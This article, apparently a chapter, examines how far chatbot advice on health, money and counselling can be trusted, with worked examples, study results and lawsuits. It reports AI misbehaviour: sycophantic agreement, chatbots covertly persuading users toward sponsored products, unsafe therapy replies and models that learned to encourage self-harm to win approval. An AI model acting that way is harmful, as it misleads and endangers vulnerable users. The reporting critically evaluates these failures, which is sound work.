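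Many people also have no better option. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with search engines and people's own knowledge, which are the realistic alternatives for someone without a doctor. The older chatbots neither improved nor detectably worsened people's decisions about what to do.

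### A symptom question worked through

Suppose a woman writes, "My calf has been sore since I got back from holiday. I think I pulled a muscle. Is that likely?" The chatbot says that it sounds really uncomfortable and that she is probably right, because pulled calf muscles are very common. It describes five stretches and tells her to see a doctor if she is worried, but it doesn't ask her any questions.

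| What she notices | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | Nothing, if the chatbot is always sympathetic. Models that researchers had trained to be warmer made more medical errors. |
| Agreement that it is a pulled muscle | Little, because she suggested it. |
| Five detailed stretches | Nothing as a diagnosis. They assume that the problem is a muscle. |
| "See a doctor if you are worried" | Nothing, if it ends every health answer. It also doesn't say what should worry her. |
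| No questions | A sign that the answer rests only on the few facts she typed. |

A blood clot in a deep vein of the leg can feel like a pulled muscle. The chatbot has no information on whether one of the user's calves is swollen, warm or red, or whether she sat through a long flight, is pregnant, takes a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen, has had a recent operation or has had a clot before. It also can't examine her leg or order a scan.

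Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of people who send a message like hers have a clot, and that the chatbot reassures 90% of those who don't have one and 60% of those who do. Its reassurance lowers her chance of having a clot from 5% to about 3.4%. Now suppose she remembers that she had a ten-hour flight and sees that only the sore calf is swollen, a combination four times as common in people with a clot as in those without. These facts, which nobody asked her about, raise her chance to about 12%, a much larger change than the one from the chatbot's whole reply.

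She can start a new conversation and describe the flight and the swelling, leaving out her theory about the muscle. She can then ask what else the chatbot needs to know, how soon she should be seen and what would make this an emergency. She should see a doctor even if the second answer is also reassuring. The physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study judged that someone with swelling in one calf after long-haul travel should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or go to the emergency department. If she becomes breathless or has chest pain, she should call an ambulance, because a clot may have reached her lungs.

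### Signs that need urgent care whatever the chatbot says

The ChatGPT Health researchers advise people with certain symptoms to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) names the first four of the signs below, as well as thoughts of self-harm. The others come from the emergencies that doctors wrote for the two studies:

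- chest pain, especially sudden, tearing pain that spreads to the back
- shortness of breath
- a severe allergic reaction, such as swelling that affects breathing
- new confusion or another sudden change in mental state
- sudden weakness or numbness on one side of the body
- a sudden, extremely severe headache, or a headache with fever and a stiff neck
- an asthma attack that an inhaler doesn't fully relieve
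- thirst, nausea and high blood sugar in someone with type 1 diabetes

Anyone who has thoughts of self-harm should contact a crisis line, which is 988 in the United States, or go to an emergency department.

The list is not complete, and a frightening symptom that isn't on it may be just as urgent. Other symptoms, such as Tierney's trouble swallowing or bloating that lasts more than three weeks, need a doctor soon but aren't emergencies. A user with any of these signs can still ask a chatbot to help write down what happened and which medicines she takes, as long as this doesn't delay getting help.

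## Money advice

Much of a chatbot's financial advice is arithmetic, so users can check more of it than they can of its medical advice. The rest depends on the user's circumstances and on whether anyone who shapes the advice profits from what the user does next.

David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to pay off debt or put more into his Roth IRA, a US retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the Roth and he took the advice, according to WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* He says that hearing his plans look fine calms his anxiety about money. That reassurance isn't evidence that the Roth was the better choice, which depends heavily on the interest rate on his debt.

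### Following the advice for a lifetime

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The program picked messages written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
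2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program drew the year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, in line with US data.

The table compares the people who wrote the messages with the simulated people who followed the advice every year.

| | What respondents reported | Following the advice every year |
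|---|---|---|
| Own any shares | about two-thirds | nearly everyone |
| Average portion of savings in shares | about 30% | about 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 saved | more than 20% in every age group | almost nobody after age 30 |

The advice also put most of the shares in diversified funds and reduced them after about age 45, as standard economic theory recommends.

The comparison makes the chatbot's advice look more effective than it would be in practice, because the simulated people, unlike real people, start without debts, never borrow and follow every instruction for decades. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to respondents' actual finances, share ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. One of the researchers, Tim de Silva, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the advice is better than talking to friends and family or doing simple internet searches.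 That is plausible, but the study compared the advice with what people already did, not with advice from friends or searches.

### Where the advice failed

The most serious failure came after job loss. When simulated income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with ample savings. In the economists' model, which calculates the best lifetime spending plan, spending barely fell because people drew on their savings. Someone who followed the chatbot's advice would cut back sharply without using the money she had saved for such a time.

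Adding the missing figures to people's messages hardly changed this. The researchers got better results with their own message, which gave all the figures, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning. A user who loses her job could at least ask directly how much of the lost income her savings should replace, and for how long.

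The advice also neglected rebalancing. Suppose someone wants 60% of her savings in shares, and has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by half, they make up 69% of the total, and she would have to move $12,000 into bonds to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2's advice mostly covered where to put new savings and left existing holdings unadjusted, and the researchers' own message didn't fix this.

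Many recommendations were rules of thumb. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a familiar rule among financial advisers. The answers also varied when the researchers sent the same messages five times, with a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the recommended portion in shares. An exact percentage from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it has worked out what suits the user.

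Women's messages led to portfolios with about 3 percentage points less in shares than men's, and to about 4% less wealth at age 60. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that gave no sign of the writer's gender. The total gap in a single year's advice was 1.5 points, with about two-thirds coming from differences in what men and women wrote and a third from the label alone.

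Holding fewer shares can suit someone who dislikes risk. But this woman's gender doesn't show what savings she has or how she would react to a loss, so that part of the gap is based on a generalisation about women. She can leave her gender out and say how large a fall in her savings she could bear.

Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra handled job loss and rebalancing in much the same way, so asking a second chatbot would probably not have exposed either failure.

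### Whether users can tell good advisers from bad

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 60 people play investors with assigned preferences, such as wanting steady dividends. A chatbot interviewed each participant, then discussed four shares with them. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers scored how closely their rankings matched an expert's. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and a negative score means the order tended to be reversed.

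| Chatbot | All participants | Interview captured most preferences | Interview failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the interview | 0.11 | – | – |
| Used the interview | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Used it, extroverted manner | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Used it, conscientious manner | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

When a chatbot misunderstood investors, it tended to steer them towards the wrong shares. The misunderstandings arose because some participants confused investment terms and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed.

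Participants hardly noticed the difference in quality. They rated the chatbot that used the interview and the one that ignored it equally competent, at 5.69 out of 7. They were also more willing to use the extroverted adviser again than the conscientious one (5.46 versus 4.89). Among participants whom both versions had understood, the extroverted one also earned more emotional trust. It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more doubt.

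The evidence is too weak to conclude that people preferred the worse adviser, because only 31 people compared the two personalities and Takayanagi and colleagues don't report a test of whether the difference in guidance between the personalities could be due to chance. The model, Llama-3.1 8B, was also small even at the time, and nobody had money at stake. It is safer to conclude that satisfaction with a financial chatbot is almost no evidence of its quality.

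### What people say they have lost

Surveys show that many people ask chatbots about money, but they differ on how many end up worse off for it. WLRN reports that in a survey of 4,000 Americans by JD Power, a data analytics company, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. More than a third of those users said it had helped them make smarter decisions. CBS News' *More people turning to AI chatbots for financial advice* reports that a survey by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, put use at 66% of Americans. That figure has no three-month limit, and it is high enough that it may cover only people who use AI rather than all adults.

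A little more than half of Credit Karma's respondents said they had made a poor financial decision or mistake based on what AI told them. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice (PBS News, *take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt*, 2026). In Uswitch's British poll, only about 2.4% of adults reported losing money. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and the eightfold gap between the last two suggests that the wording and the sample matter a great deal.

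The American figures, like Uswitch's, are weak evidence because they rely on respondents' own judgement that the advice caused their loss. They also miss losses that people don't notice, such as an avoidable fee or an unclaimed employer contribution. The surveys don't show how the same people would have done without a chatbot. Those who commissioned them also have a stake in the subject, most plainly Pearl.com, which sells access to human experts.

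### Whose interests shape the answer

If businesses pay a chatbot company to mention their products, the company has the same conflict of interest as an adviser on commission. GPT-5.2 already names products without being asked. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, it mentioned Vanguard products in 7% of its answers, although fewer than 3% of people had named any specific fund or share. Nothing suggests that Vanguard paid for this, but a paid recommendation would fit naturally into such an answer.

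*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. The 2,012 participants, all regular readers, chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

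| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

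The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, and people who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels did not significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot also didn't value their books noticeably less, since they kept the book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. Being happy with a choice therefore doesn't rule out having been steered towards it.

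People may be easier to steer towards a free novel than towards a mortgage, because they can compare mortgage interest rates. But most readers know what they enjoy, while few people can judge an investment fund. Salvi and colleagues show what models can do when told to persuade, not that any company tells them to.

ChatGPT, the chatbot that people in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey used most for money questions, now carries advertising. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the company began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, and by 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company permits some financial advertising and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI says that it labels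 ads clearly, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT says. Users can't check from inside a conversation whether ads influence the answers.

ChatGPT shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*. People short of money are therefore more likely to see them. In JD Power's survey, the largest group using AI for financial advice was people it called "overextended", who may be over budget and in debt.

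OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of sponsored agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent that a business has paid for. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* explains that businesses in the United States can also publish a separately labelled agent for free. The closest condition in Salvi and colleagues' experiments is the labelled persuader, which 55.5% of people followed. A user can treat such an agent as a shop assistant, useful for a product's details but not for deciding whether to buy it.

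Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since it was called Bing Chat, while Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay ad-free.

### What stands behind a regulated adviser

A regulated adviser may be just as friendly as a chatbot, but the law attaches consequences to the advice.

| | US investment adviser | UK investment adviser | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Must act in the client's best interest (a fiduciary duty) | Must recommend only what suits the client, and act to deliver good outcomes | The company's terms and general consumer law |
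| Conflicts of interest | Must avoid them or disclose them fully | Can't take commission from providers on new retail investments | The company's own advertising policy |
| Records | Must keep written advice, generally for five years | Must explain in writing why the advice is suitable | The chat history, if the user keeps it |
| Redress | Regulators, courts or arbitration | A free ombudsman, and a compensation scheme if the firm has failed | Probably only the courts |

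US investment advisers' duties come from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It is unsettled whether the Act could apply to a general chatbot. US brokers work under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which lets them earn commission but forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the customer's when they make a recommendation. In Britain, firms need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give personal investment advice, and someone who follows advice from an unauthorised company's chatbot can't complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An authorised firm that uses a chatbot to advise its clients remains responsible for the advice.

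A British rule bars firms from making a personal recommendation if they can't get the information they need to judge what suits the client. An adviser who follows the rule will make one only after learning the relevant facts, so her willingness to recommend something is evidence that she knows them. A general chatbot has no such obligation and will usually answer even when the user has left out relevant facts.

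These duties don't guarantee good advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research finding that human advisers are often expensive, can give poor advice and sometimes have conflicts of interest or commit misconduct. A British adviser who charges a percentage of the client's investments still earns more if the client invests spare money than if the client uses it to pay off a mortgage. Mortgage brokers can still take commission. The protection also depends on the adviser being genuine. Clients can check this on the FCA's register or, in the United States, on the regulators' free adviser and broker databases.

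### Debt or pension: a case worked through

Suppose a woman in Britain has £100 a month to spare and owes money on a credit card at 24% a year. She asks a chatbot whether to pay down the card or put more into her pension. It congratulates her on thinking ahead and recommends the pension, because "tax relief gives you an instant 25% return".

The 25% is correct. For a basic-rate taxpayer, £100 of take-home pay becomes £125 in a pension. But she would get the same relief if she paid the card first and saved later, so the chatbot was wrong to count it as an advantage of saving first. The table shows what happens to one month's £100 over a year, assuming the pension grows by 5% and she later puts the money freed by repaying the card, including the interest saved, into her pension.

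| Plan | In her pension after a year, no employer match | If her employer matches what she adds now |
|---|---|---|
| Pension now | £131 | £263 |
| Card now, pension in a year | £155 | £155 |

The card should come first unless her pension contribution is matched. In that case the pension is better, because she would lose this year's match by waiting. (The last figure assumes her later savings will use up next year's match anyway.) But she gets the match only once, while the card's interest keeps compounding. If the £100 of debt would otherwise stay on the card for four years, the matched pension is still slightly ahead, at £304 to £296. After five years it is behind, at £319 to £366.

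She can check all of this with a calculator, her card statement and her employer's pension booklet. The 5% growth is a guess, but without a match the result would be the same at any return below 24%.

She can also test whether the chatbot uses the interest rate by asking the same question in a new conversation with a rate of 4%. At that rate, the two plans are almost equal without a match, at £131 and £130. If the chatbot recommends the pension just as firmly at 24% as at 4%, its recommendation is not evidence of which plan is better for her.

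The remaining facts are ones she hasn't mentioned:

- **Savings.** If she has none, an emergency fund may come before extra pension saving, because she normally can't touch a pension before 55 (57 from April 2028).
- **Job security.** If she may soon lose her job, money locked in a pension won't pay the rent.
- **Other debts.** Arrears on rent, council tax or energy are more urgent than the card, because she could lose her home or her supply.
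- **How quickly she will clear the card.** This decides whether the match is worth taking first, and she may not know it herself.

A chatbot can reverse a confident answer when a user adds facts or presses it. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, asked an AI model how to structure her business when her husband joined it. It firmly told her to become an S corporation, then recommended an LLC after she pressed it and added details, WLRN reports. It is unclear from her account whether the details or the pressing changed the answer. Putting all the facts in one message in a new conversation would help show which it was.

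ChatGPT now lets users connect their bank accounts, according to Quartz. This could supply some of the figures a user leaves out. The accounts might show her card balance and lack of savings, but not that her employer is about to close her office.

A chatbot's reassurance may also mean little even when the next step it suggests is right. CBS News sent ChatGPT a test message describing someone with $25,000 of card debt, a monthly income of $8,000 before tax and monthly expenses of $10,000. ChatGPT called the situation "tough but fixable". This person falls at least $2,000 further behind every month. Whether that can be fixed depends on which expenses can be cut, and the message didn't list them. ChatGPT also suggested a nonprofit credit counsellor, who could ask about them.

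The woman with the credit card can get similar help. MoneyHelper, a government-backed service, gives guidance on pensions and debt, and debt charities can go through her whole budget. Both are free and take only her time, so the checking rule favours asking them before she commits money that she can't withdraw for decades.

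## Counselling and emotional support

Warmth is part of a counsellor's job, whereas a debt adviser can be brusque and still get the sums right. People who feel understood are more willing to say what troubles them and to come back. But warmth is poor evidence of good judgement. A chatbot's sympathetic reply may comfort a lonely user without giving her any reason to think it would notice if she were in danger.

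### The therapeutic alliance

Psychologists call the working relationship between a therapist and a client the *therapeutic alliance*. They usually measure it by asking the client, in a questionnaire, whether the two agree on goals and how to pursue them, and whether they trust each other. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) calls a strong alliance one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment.

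Researchers now ask chatbot users similar questions. Users of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a similar result for trust. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), a trial with distressed university students, those who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher tended to improve by about 0.58 standard deviations more, and they also used the chatbot more.

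The link between alliance and improvement is stronger than the one between satisfaction and quality in financial advice. But it doesn't prove that the alliance caused the improvement, since people who are getting better may think more kindly of whatever they are using. An alliance rating also means less for a chatbot than for a human therapist, who earns trust partly by noticing what the client leaves out and telling her when she seems to be wrong. The American Psychological Association warns of a "false sense of therapeutic alliance" with chatbots, because the relationship is one-sided and many of them tend to agree with the user. A strong sense of alliance is therefore a modest sign that the conversations are helping the user, but not a sign that they are safe.

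### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known favourable evidence is the Therabot trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) recruited 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

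The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A fall of 5 points counts as clinically meaningful.

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The Therabot group's improvement passed the 5-point threshold, but people on the waiting list improved by more than a third as much. At four weeks, Therabot's advantage was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. These effects are large, but their confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.3 or 0.4 to 1.3 or 1.4.

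The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal on a British site that reviews mental health research, lists several limits of the Therabot trial. Participants knew which group they were in, about 27% were receiving other treatment, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI study are probably open to AI. Comparison with a waiting list also gives only weak evidence of why Therabot worked, because the attention and daily prompts may have helped as much as the therapy. But a waiting list fairly represents what many people would otherwise get. The appraisal cites the head of a British mental health trust, who said in 2025 that waits for psychological therapy exceeded a year.

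Safety in the trial depended heavily on people. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, point out that the researchers excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and used a second model to flag crises. Staff also read every reply after Therabot sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so if Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected only about one reply in 2,000. They still made one correction for every eight participants.

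People who use an ordinary chatbot don't have the trial's screening or staff. Heinz and colleagues themselves wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical-level symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

A later pilot, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), tested a therapy chatbot and an ordinary one with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 were to use an app built to deliver short, goal-directed therapy, 60 were to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 received nothing. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more in both chatbot groups than in the third group, by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had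 a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

The therapy app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. Talking regularly about one's problems may therefore account for much of the benefit, regardless of technique. The pilot was too small to settle this, and only 39% of the app's users and 62% of ChatGPT's completed all nine sessions. The pilot still adds to the research on general chatbots, which the American Psychological Association's advisory said did not yet allow strong conclusions.

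The trial with university students compared a chatbot with face-to-face group therapy, a tougher comparison than a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the students using the chatbot were less anxious, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Together, the trials make it plausible that chatbots can relieve milder distress, at least for a few weeks. They are much less informative about danger, because a harmful reply to one participant in a hundred would barely change a group's average score.

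### Unsafe replies

Moore and colleagues looked directly for dangerous replies. They wrote ten messages showing suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, or obsessions and compulsions, based on guides used to train and direct therapists. They judged the reply to each message with a yes-or-no test. In one message, the writer could not understand why people behaved normally "when I know I'm actually dead", and a reply was appropriate only if it told the writer that they were probably alive.

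| Who replied | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| 16 human therapists | 93% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, all symptoms | under 80% |
| The same models, suicidal thoughts | about 80% |
| GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, delusions | about 45% |
| Five commercial therapy chatbots, all symptoms | about 50% |

Many of the failed replies were sympathetic, so a reader who judged them by tone would have found them acceptable. When a writer claimed to be dead, Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, sympathised about "difficult feelings after passing away". Another message mentioned a lost job and then asked for a fact that someone planning suicide could use. GPT-4o said it was sorry about the job and supplied the fact, though in one version of the test it also suggested professional help.

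The test was small, with two messages for each symptom, and it scored single replies. It was also strict. Every model invited the writer who claimed to be dead to say more, as a therapist might, but failed because it didn't add that the writer was alive. However, the GPT and Llama models would have done considerably worse without the instructions the researchers gave them, which were based on the therapy guides.

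Moore and colleagues also tested for stigma by giving the models descriptions of people, taken from a US national survey, and asking questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about people with mental health conditions 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither did so for people with everyday troubles. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give such answers in a survey and still treat a user well. But a user who mentions her drinking can't tell from a gentle reply whether the same bias is affecting the advice.

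For breaches of professional standards, the most detailed study is Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025). Seven trained peer counsellors spent 18 months instructing models to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They tried out the results on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real counselling transcripts. The study describes 15 kinds of violation, including these:

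- **Validating harmful beliefs.** A client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this "quite a heavy burden" for her to bear. The psychologists thought it should have questioned the belief.
- **Abandonment.** A client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot said it was unable to help and told the client to talk to a professional or someone trusted, without naming a service or giving a number.
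- **Deceptive empathy.** The chatbot used phrases such as "I see you" and "Oh, dear friend", which one psychologist considered misleading because there is nobody behind them who sees or feels anything.

A user loses little when a chatbot declines a factual question it would have answered wrongly. But a distressed person may experience a refusal as another rejection, so declining is safe only if the chatbot also helps them reach someone who can support them.

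Iftikhar and colleagues show how an AI counsellor can fail, but they give no failure rates and no comparison with human counsellors. The clients' lines in the simulated sessions came from conversations with people, so the clients could not react to what the chatbot wrote. One peer counsellor said of a model's mistakes, "I am knowledgeable enough to redirect it in the right direction," but most people who turn to a chatbot in distress lack that knowledge.

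### Newer models and longer conversations

All the models in these two studies are now old, so their failure rates should not be applied to current ones. However, *FIGS* found that newer models still tend to agree with users. Safety training may not remove the problem, and Moore and colleagues cite a study that suggests a possible reason. Researchers trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded encouragement of self-harm. The models learned to recognise those users and encourage them to self-harm.

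Longer conversations may add to the risk. When Moore and colleagues placed their test messages after 50, 100 or more turns of real therapy transcripts, the models' replies got slightly better, but those transcripts gave the models a human therapist's replies to follow. In a user's own conversation, the earlier replies are the chatbot's own, including any mistakes. Munnangi and Savage found that wrong medical answers became more common over just three turns, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Tests of single replies therefore hardly cover the situation of a user who has talked to a chatbot every night for three months.

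### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long use of ChatGPT. Their complaints are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it is to blame.

Adam Raine died by suicide at the age of 16. In the case his parents brought against OpenAI in 2025, they allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse" of the product. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over nine months. If that is right, the number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a chatbot handles risk, because the conversation can continue after each one.

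Stephanie Gray's son, Austin Gordon, died in 2025 at the age of 40. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant and "an unlicensed therapist" and then encouraged his suicide, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. OpenAI called the death "very tragic" and said it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world support.

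In a third case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. OpenAI had argued that a parallel case in a California court made this one improper. The judge disagreed, but did not decide what ChatGPT did or whether it caused the deaths.

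Eight US states have also filed lawsuits alleging harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Lawsuits can't provide an error rate for chatbots, because suicide usually has several causes and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. Moore and colleagues mention a survey of more than a thousand users of Replika, a companion chatbot, some of whom said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. The court cases may, however, eventually produce a full record of what a chatbot wrote to a person at risk over several months.

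### Reliability without a single right answer

"Should I forgive my brother?" has no single correct answer, and two good counsellors might respond to it differently. But some replies are wrong, such as one that misses a threat of suicide. Reliability in counselling can therefore mean how often a chatbot does what any competent counsellor should do, and whether its users get better.

| What a reliable counsellor does | How researchers can test it | What a user can observe |
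|---|---|---|
| Recognises risk | Send messages that contain known warning signs and count the misses | Very little. She may not see the risk herself. |
| Challenges harmful beliefs | Check whether replies question a belief that is false or damaging | Whether it ever disagrees with her, but often not whether it should have |
| Refers on | Check whether it directs people at risk to a suitable service | Whether it named a person or service, but not whether it should have done so earlier |
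| Helps people over time | Compare symptoms in a randomised trial | Whether she feels and functions better, but not how she would have been without it |

*When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) uses scenarios based on Chinese professional rules to test, among other things, whether a model distinguishes counselling from diagnosis and treatment and picks a suitable service. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores a model's ethical reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of five principles in the American Psychological Association's code. Such scores let researchers compare models, but a model that reasons well about a duty may not carry it out well with a frightened person. Moore and colleagues note that American psychiatrists cannot become board-certified on a written exam alone, because examiners must also watch them interview patients.

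The table also shows why users' reports are a poor guide to safety. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of US adults with diagnosed mental health conditions who use language models. Almost half had used them for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful. Nine per cent had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies or had similar problems, but that figure includes only the failures people noticed. A reply that misses a warning sign or agrees with a false belief can feel like good support, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it endorsed their side of a quarrel.

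Progress over time is the easiest of the four for a user to record. She can fill in the PHQ-9 before she starts and every two weeks afterwards. It is free and covers the previous two weeks. The scores of people on Therabot's waiting list fell by 2.6 points in a month, so a similar fall is weak evidence that the chatbot is helping. A rising score is a reason to see a doctor or therapist. So is any answer other than "not at all" to the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, even if the total is falling.

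### Advice for users

The American Psychological Association advises people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified professional, but accepts that they may support existing treatment. The association represents psychologists, whose work chatbots might replace, but its reasons mostly agree with the research above. Its advice is hardest to follow for people who have no professional to see. Moore and colleagues put the share of Americans who receive the mental health care they need at 48%. For someone with mild symptoms and a long wait for care, the trials give some support for using a chatbot in the meantime, with precautions.

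Chatbots are safest to use where a mistake would soon be noticed or do little harm, such as putting feelings into words before an appointment. The association gives the example of practising introductions to ease social anxiety, provided the person then tries them with other people.

As in the tests for sycophancy, it helps to describe only what happened and leave out one's own view of it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues despise him, and it replies that this must be very isolating, accepting his belief without asking what happened. In a new conversation he could write, "Two colleagues laughed as I walked past. What are the possible reasons?" This does not protect someone who has lost touch with reality, because he will not recognise which part is interpretation and needs another person to notice.

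People with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder have a particular reason to limit their use of chatbots, which the association warns can feed a cycle of seeking reassurance. A chatbot will answer the same question repeatedly, which makes the cycle easy to continue. Asking about the same worry for the fifth time is a sign to stop, even if the answer is comforting. The association also advises users to leave out identifying details and to tell their therapist or doctor which tools they use and what advice they have received.

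### Advice for relatives and clinicians

Relatives can often notice changes that the user misses. The association asks parents to watch for changes in sleep or usual activities, withdrawal from other people and mentions of an AI friend. If someone suddenly adopts ideas from a single source, it is also worth talking with them about that source. The association recommends talking openly about what these tools can and can't do. This matters especially with teenagers, 33% of whom would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person, according to a finding cited in the advisory.

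Product features can't replace that attention. In May 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*. Some such features work only for adults who have agreed to them in advance, so relatives can't count on a warning.

Clinicians should ask every patient about chatbots. In the American Psychological Association's 2026 survey, 77% of psychologists said patients had used AI for support or a related purpose, and 13% said patients had formed an intimate or relationship-like connection with a chatbot. These figures come from *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy*, a blog post by Wysa, which sells a mental health chatbot.

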